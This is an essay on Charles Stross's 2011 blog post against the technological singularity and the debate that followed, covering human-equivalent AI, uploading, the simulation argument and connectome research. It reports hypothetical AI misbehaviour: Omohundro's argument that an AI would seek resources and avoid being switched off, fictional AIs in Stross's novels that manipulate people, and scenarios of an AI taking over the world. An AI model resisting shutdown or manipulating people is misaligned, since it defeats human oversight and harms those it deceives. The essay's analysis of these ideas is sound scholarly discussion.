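# Charles Stross's "Three arguments against the singularity" (2011)

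## Why Stross wrote the post and what it claims

"Three arguments against the singularity" is a short essay that the British science-fiction writer Charles Stross published on his blog on 22 June 2011. The singularity is a supposed future point at which machines more intelligent than humans change the world so fast that people living before it cannot predict what follows. Stross thought it unlikely. He also doubted two ideas often associated with it: that people will one day copy their minds into computers, and that we may already be living inside a computer simulation. Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) brought the essay to a wider audience the same day, and an economist, an AI researcher and several futurists replied within days.

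Stross, born in 1964, trained as a pharmacist, then studied computer science and worked as a programmer during the dot-com boom. Two of his early novels deal directly with the singularity. *Singularity Sky* (2003) has a near-godlike intelligence, the Eschaton, in the background. *Accelerando* (2005) follows three generations of one family through the singularity, while machines take the planets apart to build computers out of them. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) called *Accelerando* the quintessential novel of the genre.

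Readers had reason to take Stross for a believer. According to HiLobrow's *Hadron Age SF (42)*, he told an interviewer when *Accelerando* came out that he took mature nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) as a given by the late 21st century, and saw "no real practical stumbling blocks" to connecting brains directly to computers. His own reading of the book is much darker. Commenting on the post *Accelerando as a slow reasonably nice takeoff story* on LessWrong, a forum where many members expect superhuman AI, he pointed out that most of humanity is dead by the eighth of the book's nine chapters. The narrator, apparently a robot cat, is a superintelligent AI that has worked out that people are easier to manipulate when they think they are dealing with a pet. By 2008 the singularity was already "old hat" for Stross, according to a Guardian interview excerpted in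 *The Rapture of the Nerds* (Canavan, 2008).

### The ideas Stross took for granted

Stross told readers who did not know Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity, Hans Moravec's concept of mind uploading and Nick Bostrom's simulation argument to read them before continuing.

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, set out the usual version of the singularity in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He predicted that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He reasoned that once minds greater than ours drive technical progress, progress speeds up and can produce a still greater mind in less time than the last one took. He compared this change to the rise of humankind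 among the animals. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the same feedback loop in the 1960s and called it an "intelligence explosion".

Vinge named four ways a singularity could come about: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Stross's essay covers only the first of these, plus uploading, which is not on Vinge's list. A biologist commenting on the post thought that amplified human intelligence, which the essay leaves out, was the only kind of singularity likely to happen at all.

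Two of Vinge's steps matter for what Stross went on to argue. Vinge had little doubt that once engineers could match human intelligence in a machine, they could exceed it shortly afterwards. Stross accepted that order of events and attacked the earlier stage, the human-equivalent machine. Vinge also held that nobody could stop the process by law or custom, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures that someone else gets it first. Stross had a different picture of what people would want from their machines. (Vinge was no dogmatist about any of this. He allowed that single neurons might compute far more than most researchers believed, in which case the hardware of 1993 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain and the singularity might never come.)

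The usual terms for how long the change would take are hard and slow take-off. In a hard take-off, AI goes from human level to far above it within hours to months, while in a slow one this takes years or decades. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said a hard take-off might take less than 100 hours, without obvious warning signs, and found it difficult to be optimistic about. He was more hopeful about the slow version, which he called "soft", and gave *Accelerando* as one example of it.

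Well before 2011, people used the word "singularity" for several different claims. In *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), Bostrom separated three of them: that technical progress becomes extremely fast, that superintelligence arrives, and that nobody can know beforehand what comes afterward. He doubted the third and thought it unfortunate that some people had built it into the definition. Stross mostly disputes the second, the arrival of superintelligence.

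Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, means copying the structure of a brain into a computer so that the person's mind runs there. In the version Stross credited to Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, artificial parts gradually replace the brain's tissue until the whole brain is synthetic and anyone with the equipment can copy it. Uploading is relevant to the singularity because an uploaded mind could run faster than a biological one. Bostrom had suggested in 1998 that the first, weak superintelligences might be uploads of outstanding people on fast hardware.

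Bostrom's 2003 simulation argument starts from the premise that an advanced civilisation could run a great many simulations of its ancestors, with conscious people in them. Either almost no civilisation does this, or simulated people vastly outnumber the original ones and we are probably simulated.

### The quarrel of 2009

Stross had already argued publicly about the singularity in early March 2009, when he published *The 21st century: FAQ*, a list of questions and answers mostly about cities, resources, politics and religion. His answer on the singularity began "Forget it." His reasons concerned what people should do in the meantime more than what machines could become. A singularity that took an interest in us would void all our plans anyway, but if none came, a society that had waited for AIs to save it from rising seas or oil shortages would be in serious trouble. He therefore advised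 planning as though the singularity will not happen, a reversal of Pascal's Wager. Pascal had argued that a prudent person should live as though God exists, since the possible reward is so large.

He also called it "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some evangelical Christians that God will lift the faithful to heaven at the end of days. The American Interest credits the joke to Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*. Michael Anissimov, a blogger who campaigned for the singularity, disliked the joke. In a reply reprinted in Futurismic's *Zingback! Anissimov vs Stross*, he said that *Accelerando* "sucked" and called the singularity a very likely event for any species that survives long enough to enhance its own intelligence. Even if no machine ever thought in a qualitatively better way, he argued, copying minds as software or linking brains through computers would multiply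 human capacities by a hundred to a thousand times.

Both men then commented on the post. Stross compared the matter to an engineering project, where nobody sensible relies on a part that nobody has started designing, let alone one that nobody can define. He described himself as agnostic about whether a singularity would be good for humanity, and as a writer who had found a neat idea and wanted to explore it. He wrote that he would like to live long enough to live forever, but he was not going to base his life on being able to do so on 27 January 2031 or any other date. Anissimov replied that hardly anyone did. He said many advocates thought a successful singularity might never occur, and he saw the missing engineering as a reason for more research.

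Anissimov had the better case on the religious comparison. If a forecast resembles a hope of heaven, that is evidence about the people who believe it, but very little evidence about machines. Stross's claim in the FAQ that the event would pass 99.999% of humanity by is also hard to reconcile with an intelligence explosion, which would have side effects for everybody, though he did add "unless we're very unlucky". But his worry about priorities had some basis. One reader quoted Anissimov as writing elsewhere that a technology's relevance to humanity's future depends largely on whether it contributes to superintelligence, and that the rest is "just decoration". The reader wondered whether a cure for AIDS counted as decoration.

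### The post of June 2011

Stross wrote *Three arguments against the singularity* (June 2011) because readers of *Accelerando* kept writing to him on the assumption that he was a "fire-breathing extropian zealot". The extropians were a 1990s movement that looked to technology to overcome ageing, death and the other limits of biology. Stross had taken part in their online discussions since the early 1990s and drew on them for *Accelerando*, but he had never been an extropian. He wanted to correct that impression, and summarised his case against the singularity by saying that Santa Claus does not exist.

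It is less certain why Stross wrote the post that week. In a June 2011 LessWrong discussion of the post, a member reported that he had emailed questions about AI to both Stross and the economist Robin Hanson the weekend before. Hanson published his own sceptical piece about self-improving AI at almost the same time as Stross, and the member did not think this was a coincidence. The emails plausibly prompted Stross's post, since he had answered the questions. Hanson had declined the interview, so the timing is the only evidence that they prompted his.

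In *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson attributed the post to a personal revulsion against being associated with singularity fans. One of his readers thought "annoyance" with zealots was more accurate, and Stross's own comments fit that description better. He wrote under the post that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen", but was very tired of cheerleaders who demanded to know exactly when they could leave their bodies behind. In the same comment, he credited Moravec with first interesting him in transhumanism, the project of improving human beings through technology.

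Before turning to the singularity, Stross also disowned libertarianism, which many extropians favoured. None of his three arguments depends on this. He objected that economic libertarianism treats people as the rational actors of 19th-century classical economics, and predicted that putting it into practice would lead to either failure or a "post-industrial feudalism". Hanson replied parenthetically that libertarian-leaning economists agree that classical economics greatly simplifies, but that one can infer little from this about how pleasant libertarian policies would be. Another reader told Stross that he was wrong not to consider himself a libertarian, and referred him to Friedrich Hayek. Stross told him to piss off. The charge of oversimplifying people fits Hayek badly, because he stressed how little any planner can know about an economy.

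Stross opens the main part of the essay by conceding that he could not prove that there would be no hard take-off, that uploading would not work, or that we are not living in a simulation. That would have required showing that some highly complex activity is impossible when nobody has seriously attempted it. He offered guesses about likelihood instead, and he thought the prospects were poor.

Stross argued that superintelligent AI is unlikely because it would have to come by way of human-equivalent AI, which is itself unlikely because people want machines that serve their needs and have little use for machines with motives of their own. He argued that uploading may be possible, but believers in an afterlife would fight it bitterly and a mind that evolved in a body would fare badly without one. The simulation argument seems impossible to test from the inside, and he also suspected that anyone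 able to simulate their ancestors would pick more interesting ones than us.

These claims are quite different in kind and take some work to combine into one case. As one LessWrong commenter summarized them, we will not build the sort of AI that could produce a singularity, we will not use uploading in ways that lead to one because we will prefer the real world or something just like it, and the chance that we are simulated gives us no reason to expect one. The same commenter pointed out that nobody had offered the simulation argument as a reason to expect a singularity soon, and wondered why Stross bothered with it. He probably included it because his correspondents believed in all three things together, and he was answering them as much as the thesis. A week later, introducing a follow-up that another LessWrong member shared as *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* (2011), he called the June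 post "a brief hit and run".

### The forecast and the advice

Stross ended with two conclusions that readers often treat as one. One is a forecast that there would be no hard take-off, slow take-off or other AI-driven exponential outburst. Machines would instead become more and more solicitous, sensing what people need and responding to it, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". His wording here, "we're not going to see", is much firmer than his opening concession or his remark about the cheerleaders. He probably thought a take-off improbable and dropped the qualifiers when he summed up.

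The other conclusion is advice. Stross did not rule out any of the three ideas, but he thought it unwise to live on the assumption that they would arrive within his lifetime, and he found little in them to build a good life on. This repeats the reversed wager of 2009, and it requires much weaker premises than the forecast does. Someone who gives the singularity a one-in-three chance of arriving by 2040 still has good reason to save for her old age and look after her teeth, since she will badly need both if it doesn't arrive and will have lost little if it does. Only someone nearly certain of the date would have good reason not to. Stross was 46 when he wrote the post and would be 66 at the end of 2030, the last year in Vinge's range, so he could grant Vinge a fair chance of being right about the dates and still give the same advice.

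The wager works as an argument against waiting for rescue, but not against preparing for danger, since people insure their homes even when they think a fire is unlikely. One commenter under the post objected in roughly this way, saying that he had never supposed Stross believed in a hard take-off, but that AI was a possible threat to humanity's survival and somebody had to examine it. Stross himself had granted in 2009 that a singularity could be "our nemesis". In 2011 he wrote that we are at risk of disaster only if we harbour self-destructive impulses, but that reassurance depends on his forecast that machines will have no ambitions of their own. If the forecast is wrong, it is still foolish to wait for machines to save us, but we can no longer conclude that we can ignore them.

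## The argument that nobody wants human-equivalent AI, and the replies of June 2011

Stross needed only a few paragraphs for his case against superhuman AI, and he left some of the steps for the reader to fill in. In the copy of the post on CodeProject, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Superhuman AI, if it comes, will come gradually and by way of human-equivalent AI.
2. Human intelligence grew out of human physiology, and it lasted only because it helped our ancestors survive.
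3. Traits that helped primates survive are not much use to a machine, or to people who have put time and effort into a machine and want work out of it.
4. Builders will therefore leave out the annoying parts of human nature, such as laziness, emotional instability, the need for sleep and motives of one's own.
5. Human-equivalent AI is therefore unlikely, and so is superhuman AI.

Stross did not want a self-driving car that argued about the destination, a robot housekeeper that watched sport all day, or an abandoned software project that sued him for maintenance. The most important trait here is volition, which means having wants of one's own and acting on them. Stross seems to have assumed that a machine without volition would never try to make itself cleverer.

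### What "human-equivalent" means

One commenter on the post pointed out that "human-equivalent AI" could mean a machine with a human psychology or a machine with human intellectual abilities. He thought Stross had a very weak case against the first and almost no case against the second.

The argument needs both meanings of "human-equivalent". Vinge's route to superhuman AI goes through machines that can do what people can do, and they need not be lazy or moody. The steps about what builders want concern machines with human drives. If "human-equivalent" means equal ability throughout the argument, the first step is fine, but Stross has given builders no reason to stop short of such machines. He even grants that we "clearly want machines that perform human-like tasks", and he wants them to understand speech, recognise people's motives and take hints. If the phrase means human-like motives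 throughout, the steps about builders are plausible but the first one fails, since nobody has shown that a machine needs such motives to become more intelligent than us.

One could repair the argument by adding that human ability requires human drives. Stross leaned towards this view when he called intelligence an emergent phenomenon of physiology, and the LessWrong member who had emailed him before the post understood him to think that the body plays an important role in thought. But if a machine needs volition to take hints, people who want a machine that takes hints have a reason to accept its volition. A commenter said the traditional answer to arguments like Stross's is that consciousness and volition may turn out to be necessary for something we do want, such as understanding language, driving a car or playing chess. He thought this increasingly unlikely, since machines had already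 managed half of that list without any consciousness. If ability does not require human drives, a machine can be cleverer than its owner and still be a servant.

The argument gives a decent reason to expect that most machines people pay for will lack human drives, but very little basis for predicting how capable they will become.

### Rights, and a machine with no self of its own

Stross also raised an ethical obstacle, in a parenthesis. If conscious intelligence gives human life its value, a conscious program may have rights too, and switching it off might be murder. Using genetic algorithms to evolve programs towards consciousness might be genocide, because the method involves breeding a large population of programs, keeping the best and deleting the rest. Stross called these questions "huge show-stoppers". He thought society might restrict destructive research on borderline minds, as it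 already does for human embryos, partly to avoid enabling inhumane uses of people.

This obstacle could slow research even if customers wanted machines with minds of their own, but it applies only to conscious machines. A laboratory with ethical concerns could try to build software that is as able as a person but feels nothing, provided that such software is possible and that somebody can tell whether it feels anything. The obstacle would hinder a less scrupulous laboratory even less, and one commenter imagined a company producing a dozen studies to prove that its lucrative AI was not conscious.

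Stross suggested a way around the problem, which he credited to the science-fiction writer Karl Schroeder. In this account, consciousness is a mechanism that models what is going on inside a body. People usually apply it to their own bodies, but some people with brain damage project their sense of identity onto an outside object, or are convinced that they are dead even though they know their body is alive and moving. If the mechanism can have different targets, a designer could aim it at the user. The AI would then perceive the user's needs as its own, with no self to compete with them. Stross admitted that it might harm the user by accident, but he thought it no more likely to do so deliberately than you or I are to shoot ourselves in the head. He also dismissed the idea that it would bootstrap itself to a higher intelligence with different motives.

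Stross's comparison with shooting oneself was a poor one because, as a commenter pointed out, suicide is not uncommon, especially among young men. Another commenter cited the theory that human self-awareness is a by-product of our ability to model other people's minds, in which case an AI that became very good at understanding humans might begin to understand itself. A more basic problem is that Stross's reassurance covers only the AI's own user. An AI that has adopted one person's needs has no such tie to her neighbours, and will help her swindle them if she is a swindler. It is also unclear whether the design solves the ethical problem, since the AI would still be conscious, and some people would think it worse to build a conscious being that can want nothing for itself than to build an ordinary one.

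Stross knew that the design could go wrong, because it does in his novel *Rule 34*, which was due out in July 2011. Under the post he said that he liked to take a contrarian view of ideas to see if he could break them, that he had a novel coming out in just under two weeks, and that readers should draw the obvious conclusion. The political scientist Henry Farrell (2012), in *Nudge Science Fiction II*, describes the book's AI as a spam filter run amok. It is not self-aware in the usual sense, but it models people well enough to pick out spammers and internet con artists. It manipulates other people into getting rid of them, partly by encouraging paranoia in those who are already not very stable.

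One of Farrell's readers complained that the ending did not follow, because the AI models its identity on a psychopath, the sort of person it is meant to discourage. Another guessed that it chose him because he was both a target and a useful tool. On either reading, the machine does a great deal of harm without any ordinary ambition, by doing the job it was built for too effectively. A novel is not evidence about real machines, but Stross had evidently thought of a danger that the post leaves out when it says we are at risk only if we harbour self-destructive impulses.

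### "Just because you don't want it"

Anissimov, who worked for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of superhuman AI, replied on his blog the same day. In a passage that appears alongside Futurismic's *Singularity beef, day 2*, he wrote that Stross must be one of the only non-religious thinkers who believe human-level AI is impossible. But Stross had said at the start that he couldn't prove this and was guessing at likelihoods. Others also blurred the distinction between impossible and unlikely. A summary of the debate published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, attributed to Stross the view that AI "will not/cannot/should not" mirror human intelligence. Those are three separate claims, and most of Stross's post is about what people should want and therefore what they will build.

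Anissimov's other reply addressed the argument much more directly. According to The New Atlantis, he wrote that he and his colleagues did want AIs that try to bootstrap themselves to a higher level, and added, "Just because you don't want it doesn't mean that we won't build it." Stross's argument is about what most buyers prefer, whereas a take-off might need only one capable team with unusual tastes. In the comments on Stross's post, a reader called Simon said he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a self-regarding AI tomorrow if they could. Another reader thought scientists would build conscious machines simply to learn about consciousness. Stross himself gave this side some support there, arguing that a robot lover would be much better with a theory of mind strong enough to guess its partner's unadmitted desires. He thought an emotionally satisfying one might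 threaten the survival of the species.

Stross's best answer would be about money. Enthusiasts may want human-equivalent AI, but the people with large budgets want servants. One of Farrell's readers made this case well. He thought fifty years of AI research had produced game-playing champions and self-driving cars but no machine that could chat about Dickens because hardly anybody wanted to fund one when there are a billion people to chat with for free. The strength of this answer depends on how much human-level AI would cost. A lack of customers could prevent it for a long time if it requires a vast project with no other purpose, but if ordinary commercial work supplies most of the parts, a small group might do the rest for its own reasons.

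Stross suggested that society might restrict the research. Anissimov replied that governments "are not going to stop us" and that if one country shut the work down, he and his allies would go to another. The New Atlantis compared him to a Bond villain. His tone was unfortunate for someone whose employer worried about dangerous AI, but his point about enforcement was sound, and Vinge had made a similar one in 1993. However, moving abroad works only while some country with the necessary computers and engineers will accept the researchers.

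### Why a servant might want to be cleverer

Several LessWrong members questioned the idea that a machine without human motives would have no reason to improve itself. One cited *The Basic AI Drives*, a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. It argues that a sufficiently advanced AI will tend to improve itself, protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its goal, unless its designers take care to prevent this. These are instrumental goals, which the AI seeks because they help it achieve nearly any other goal. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot. More computing power would help it win, and it cannot win if somebody turns it off, so it has a reason to acquire computing power and avoid being turned off, even if nobody gave it ambition or a fear of death.

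This is the most damaging of the replies, since it holds even if builders leave out the human drives, as Stross expects. It also undermines the user-centred design. An AI that treats its user's needs as its own takes on her reasons for acting. If she wants her illness cured and a cleverer assistant would be more likely to find the cure, the assistant has a reason to become cleverer, even without any drive of its own to do so.

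One LessWrong member read Stross as imagining AIs that behave like parts of a human body, pursuing no goals and only obeying explicit orders. Such a machine would be fairly unlikely to develop Omohundro's drives, but it would also be the kind Stross was tired of, which needs its instructions "enumerated in mind-numbingly tedious detail". To act on a hint, a machine has to work out what someone wants and choose how to achieve it, and instrumental goals can arise once it chooses its own means.

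A machine with a reason to improve itself would also have to plan ahead and know enough about its own workings to change them, and its task would have to be big enough to justify the effort. Software that books restaurant tables, for example, gains nothing by redesigning itself first. Its builders could also limit what it may do. Omohundro's argument therefore does not establish that helpful machines will bootstrap themselves. But it does show that a lack of human motives is not enough to keep machines as servants, and Stross offered practically no other reason to expect them to remain so.

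### Building what nobody understands

Alex Knapp, who wrote a technology blog for Forbes, defended Stross on 23 June in *What's the Likelihood of the Singularity?* (Knapp, 2011). He agreed that human-level AI was unlikely, though largely for a different reason than Stross's argument that people would not want to build it. Knapp argued that they would not know how, and he expected this to remain true for centuries.

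His supporting evidence varied in quality. He thought that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end in about fifteen years. He pointed out that apes, octopuses and parrots reason in ways that differ in kind from ours, which makes it harder to speak of machines progressing towards a "human level". He also wrote that grandmasters could still beat computers because computers were poor at long-term strategy. This was out of date, because the program Deep Fritz had beaten the reigning world chess champion in 2006.

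Anissimov answered that nobody had to copy a bird to fly, or a fish to build a submarine. Stross had used a similar comparison in his emailed answers to the LessWrong member. He wrote that asking about runaway AI was like asking, during a 1901 debate on powered flight, about the chances of an ornithopter, a machine with flapping wings, eventually laying eggs. The two comparisons are quite compatible, since aeroplanes do not lay eggs, as Stross would expect, and they fly faster than any bird without copying its biology.

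The comparison is less effective against Knapp. Engineers could do without feathers because they had learned something about lift, and Knapp's complaint was that nobody had found the equivalent for thought. He made the point more carefully in a comment under a later post by Anissimov, which Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* reproduces. Knapp argued that we do not know the underlying principles of general intelligence, so we have little chance of designing an artificial one. Anissimov believed we do know them, or at least the important one, which is that good reasoning follows the rules of probability, including Bayes' rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence. People constantly break these rules, for instance when they treat a fatal plane crash as thousands of times likelier than it is, and a machine could be designed to obey them. Anissimov's account makes the job sound too easy.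 A LessWrong member raised the same problem with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. He thought AIXI was as far from a real general intelligence as a Turing machine with an infinite tape is from a supercomputer that matches the brain.

A stronger answer to Knapp is that people can sometimes build a thing before they understand it. Futurismic likened his position to that of the linguist Noam Chomsky, who was then arguing with Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. Chomsky rejected reproducing a system without understanding why it works, while Norvig thought that statistics on enough data could produce the same results. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, a later essay, describes how a sceptic might have made the same objection to aircraft, on the grounds that nobody knew how birds soar without flapping or keep from crashing, and that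 evolution needed billions of generations to make them. Later in 2011, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen made a case much like Knapp's. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three ways Allen gave to get the necessary software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate one, or create something equivalent from scratch. Knapp's argument is strong against the first and much weaker against the other two.

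Ignorance is also a poor basis for confidence in either direction, so Knapp's premise supports doubt but hardly supports "centuries". In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen thought a reasonable person could put the probability of artificial intelligence anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. He would have a hard time taking 0.01 seriously, because a figure that low would require an insight into human thought that nobody yet had.

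The exchange became heated because Knapp had dismissed Anissimov's idea of working around these gaps as "just magical thinking". Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build general AI himself, objected in the comments on Forbes. IEET summarised his and Anissimov's position as being that general intelligence need not work the way human intelligence does or arise in the same way. Anissimov accused Knapp and Stross of drinking toasts to the eternal superiority of *Homo sapiens*, although neither had said that he wanted AI to fail. Futurismic reported that Knapp then apologised for his phrase but not for his argument. Knapp added that he had been saying "THE WHOLE TIME" that computers would be good at what humans are bad at and so complement human intelligence, which is close to Stross's idea of AI as a serving hand.

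### Hanson and "The Betterness Explosion"

Hanson found the post "strong on emotion, but weak on argument", and saw little disagreement between Stross and the people he was attacking. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that most thoughtful singularity fans would probably agree that builders will make AI solicitous and free of human failings where they can. But he thought we could infer little from this about when AI will appear, how fast it will improve, whether the improvement will happen in one place or everywhere, and how fast the world economy will grow as a result. He made similar objections about uploads and simulations.

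One can take this argument further than Hanson did. Even if every AI is a perfect servant, the owners of an AI company still want better AI. If they tell their machines to help design the next generation, and that generation helps design the one after, they have the feedback loop of an intelligence explosion, driven entirely by what humans want. Stross ruled out "any kind of AI-mediated exponential outburst", but obedient machines would not prevent one and might make it easier.

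Stross nevertheless took Hanson for an ally. In an update to his post, he declared it "Steam Engine day" because Hanson had just published *The Betterness Explosion* on Overcoming Bias. The piece explains why Hanson thought a singularity unlikely, and Stross told his readers to read it. Hanson begins with a parody in which somebody discovers a grand theory of betterness and uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and also better at improving the theory. After a few rounds he is so much better than everyone else that he can take over the world, so we had better hope he is a nice person. This sounds silly because "better" is a word for whatever we happen to want, and we have no reason to expect one powerful theory behind it.

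Hanson thought "intelligence" was much the same sort of word. An intelligent person or company has many useful abilities, and making something broadly smarter means improving a wide range of them, which is usually slow. He allowed an exception for anything artificially hobbled. If you drug a man until he can hardly think, you can improve nearly all his mental abilities at once by stopping the drug. Otherwise, he wanted clearer signs that a general theory of intelligence exists before he would take seriously the fear that one machine might use it to conquer the world in days or weeks.

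Readers on Overcoming Bias disputed the parallel. One called it a straw man because nothing connects a better cup of tea with a better girlfriend, whereas all kinds of intelligent behaviour might well share mechanisms that somebody could improve. Another argued that programmers don't need a general theory to improve a program, because they can add a module, test it and keep what works far faster than evolution could. A third pointed out that an AI, unlike a human infant, would arrive in a culture that already knew in detail how to make one. A commenter on the other side expected each gain to be harder than the last.

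Hanson's exception deserves more attention than he gave it. A program on slow hardware is a little like the drugged man, because a faster computer may improve many of its abilities at once. Its owners can also run more copies, and neither step requires a grand theory. These advantages make rapid progress in general more plausible. They give much less support to the claim Hanson doubted, that a single machine would leave everyone else behind, because other people can buy faster computers too.

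Hanson kept to this position. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, counts him among the best-informed critics of a "local" explosion, in which one AI and a small team start with tiny resources and quickly overtake the world. But he never shared Stross's doubts about exponential outbursts as such. In an October comment on Econlib (2011), he wrote that he expected "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, although we were not close to it yet.

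## The arguments about uploading and simulation, and how they stand now

Uploading matters more to Stross's forecast than his brief treatment of it suggests. His argument about what builders want does not cover it, because an uploaded person would already have a full set of human wants, and some of his correspondents were impatient to be uploaded. He therefore needed other reasons to expect that uploading would not lead to a take-off, and he drew them from religion and the body. He did not call uploading impossible, and wrote that only a "crude mind/body dualist" could find it obviously impossible.

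### Souls in boxes

Stross wrote that uploading "implicitly refutes" the doctrine of an immortal soul. He expected people who believe their dead are in heaven to defend that belief more fiercely than anyone had fought over abortion, leading to "a holy war to end holy wars" before uploading became widespread.

When a reader asked why, Stross answered with a dilemma. If people have immortal souls, uploading either leaves the soul behind, which believers will call killing, or traps it in a box without access to God, which they will call blasphemy. If there is no soul, and a person is only the pattern of connections in a brain, the dead have ceased to exist, and believers lose the hope of heaven for themselves and everyone they have lost.

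The dilemma is stronger than the claim it was meant to defend. Its first half shows that uploading would not refute the existence of the soul, since a believer could talk to a perfectly convincing upload and conclude that the soul is somewhere else. But the anger Stross predicted does not depend on a refutation, because anyone who thinks the procedure kills people has reason enough to oppose it.

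Several Christians replied that they saw no conflict between uploading and their faith. One asked why the soul should not go wherever the consciousness goes, since surgeons already replace worn-out body parts without anyone asking when the soul leaves. Another said that Christians had argued for centuries about intelligent beings without souls, from dwarfs to the peoples of the Americas, so a soulless upload would be nothing new to them. He expected more trouble over copying, because splitting a soul conflicts with most versions of Christian doctrine, and he thought there would probably be some violence. A churchgoer thought the theologians would cope but ordinary worshippers, "the cheeks in the seats", would not.

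On LessWrong, a member called the argument about religious opposition parochial, because China, Japan and Korea are overwhelmingly secular and could develop the technology themselves. Others objected that Christianity is very common in South Korea and that Japan is more religious than it looks. The original point still holds, because one large secular country would be enough. Abortion is also an awkward precedent for Stross, since it is widespread despite a bitter and occasionally murderous dispute. However, he predicted only that there would be a fight over uploading, not that believers would win it.

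In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?*, Michael Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 participants in all. People who were easily disgusted by sexual matters, or who cared a lot about moral purity, condemned uploading more. People who knew a lot of science fiction or were anxious about death approved of it more. Concern for purity tends to go with religious belief, so the first result gives Stross some indirect support. The result about death points the other way, because a believer who fears death might want to be uploaded in case there is no afterlife.

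### The diver among the dolphins

Stross took his practical argument from Moravec, whose account of gradually replacing brain tissue he had already told readers to look up. Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, imagined a distant future in which most of the inhabited universe has become a computer network, where programs live by trading their work for memory and computing time. An AI there handles data directly, but an uploaded human has to turn everything into something a primate can recognise, so that other programs look like animals or demons, data look like books or treasure chests, and accounting entries look like gold. Keeping up these fictions costs money. Moravec compared the upload to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding along among acrobatic dolphins. Stross dated the essay to March 1993, when it appeared in *Extropy*, the extropians' magazine.

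An uploaded mind could not simply do without a simulated body. Moravec pointed out that people in a sensory deprivation tank begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours, because a mind with no input becomes more sensitive until it finds patterns in noise. He estimated that a brain would fit into less than 10^15 bits, and that a body and its immediate surroundings might take a thousand times as much. An equally intelligent AI could do without most of the data for a body and surroundings.

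Stross also raised biophilia, the biologist E. O. Wilson's hypothesis that people have an inborn need for contact with other living things. He strongly suspected that the hardest part of uploading would be "the body and its interactions with its surroundings" rather than the mind. Even if uploading worked, he thought, biophilia would keep drawing us back to the real world, or to simulations indistinguishable from it.

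That last clause is a large concession, because if a simulated wood is as good as a real one, biophilia only adds to the computing an upload needs. A LessWrong member replied similarly that anyone able to upload a brain could simulate a body for it, and that uploads who wanted to compete with AIs could retrain their senses. People already do this to a modest extent with devices that deliver pictures through the tongue. Moravec's factor of a thousand amounts to ten doublings of storage, which would be a heavy burden on the earliest uploads but perhaps a light one a few decades later.

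Stross also stopped quoting Moravec's essay rather early. In the paragraphs that follow, Moravec's uploads discard the simulated body, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then buy replacements for their innermost thought processes from the AIs. They end up as bodiless minds that nobody could call human, in a universe full of "superminds" whose affairs are as far above ours as ours are above those of bacteria. Moravec's essay gives good reason to doubt that ordinary people would thrive after a singularity, but it is strange to cite it as an argument against a singularity.

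Hanson granted that simple, unmodified uploads would probably not be competitive in the long run. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that this leaves open whether uploads come before powerful hand-coded AI, how long nearly unmodified uploads would dominate, and how far from human the eventual winners would be. Uploads could dominate for a long time before something more competitive replaced them, as horses dominated land transport for several thousand years before lorries.

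A LessWrong member explained why uploads might set off an explosion in the period before they lose. If we can make uploads at all, we can probably make many of them and run them very fast, which could be enough even if none of them is cleverer than an ordinary person. Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of one good chip designer, each at a hundred times human speed. It gets 100,000 years of design work every year, and can use some of it to design faster chips for running the copies.

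When a reader of the post raised much the same possibility about speed, Stross answered that chipmakers were already close to the limits of miniaturisation, and that stacking circuits in layers would bring problems with heat and cost. These limits may well slow each upload down, but they do not prevent copying, since a second copy needs another machine, not a faster one. I.J. Good's feedback loop does not depend on whether the designers are software that somebody wrote or scanned. If human uploading worked and were affordable, Stross's forecast of no take-off would be very hard to defend. His best defence is that uploading is a very long way off.

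### Flies, mice and people

When Stross wrote, biologists had a complete connectome for one animal, a nematode worm with 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions at which neurons pass signals. A male fly's connectome followed in September 2026, covering 166,700 neurons in the brain and the nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) still attached to it. According to MRC LMB's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, in addition to the work done by AI.

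*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains how Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a simulation in 2024. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The connectome gives the number of synapses between any two neurons, but not the strength or delay of a synapse or the electrical properties of the cell. Shiu's team gave every neuron the same properties and multiplied all the synapse counts by a single constant, which they found by trial and error. Remarkably, the model still reproduced known circuits for feeding and grooming.

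Researchers have mapped only samples of mammal brains. In April 2025 a large project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the mouse's neurons while it watched video clips, so that they could compare structure with activity (Princeton University, 2025). A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than the sample, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*, and a human brain is about a thousand times larger again. "We are not going there anytime soon," Forrest Collman, one of the project's scientists, told The New York Times (2025).

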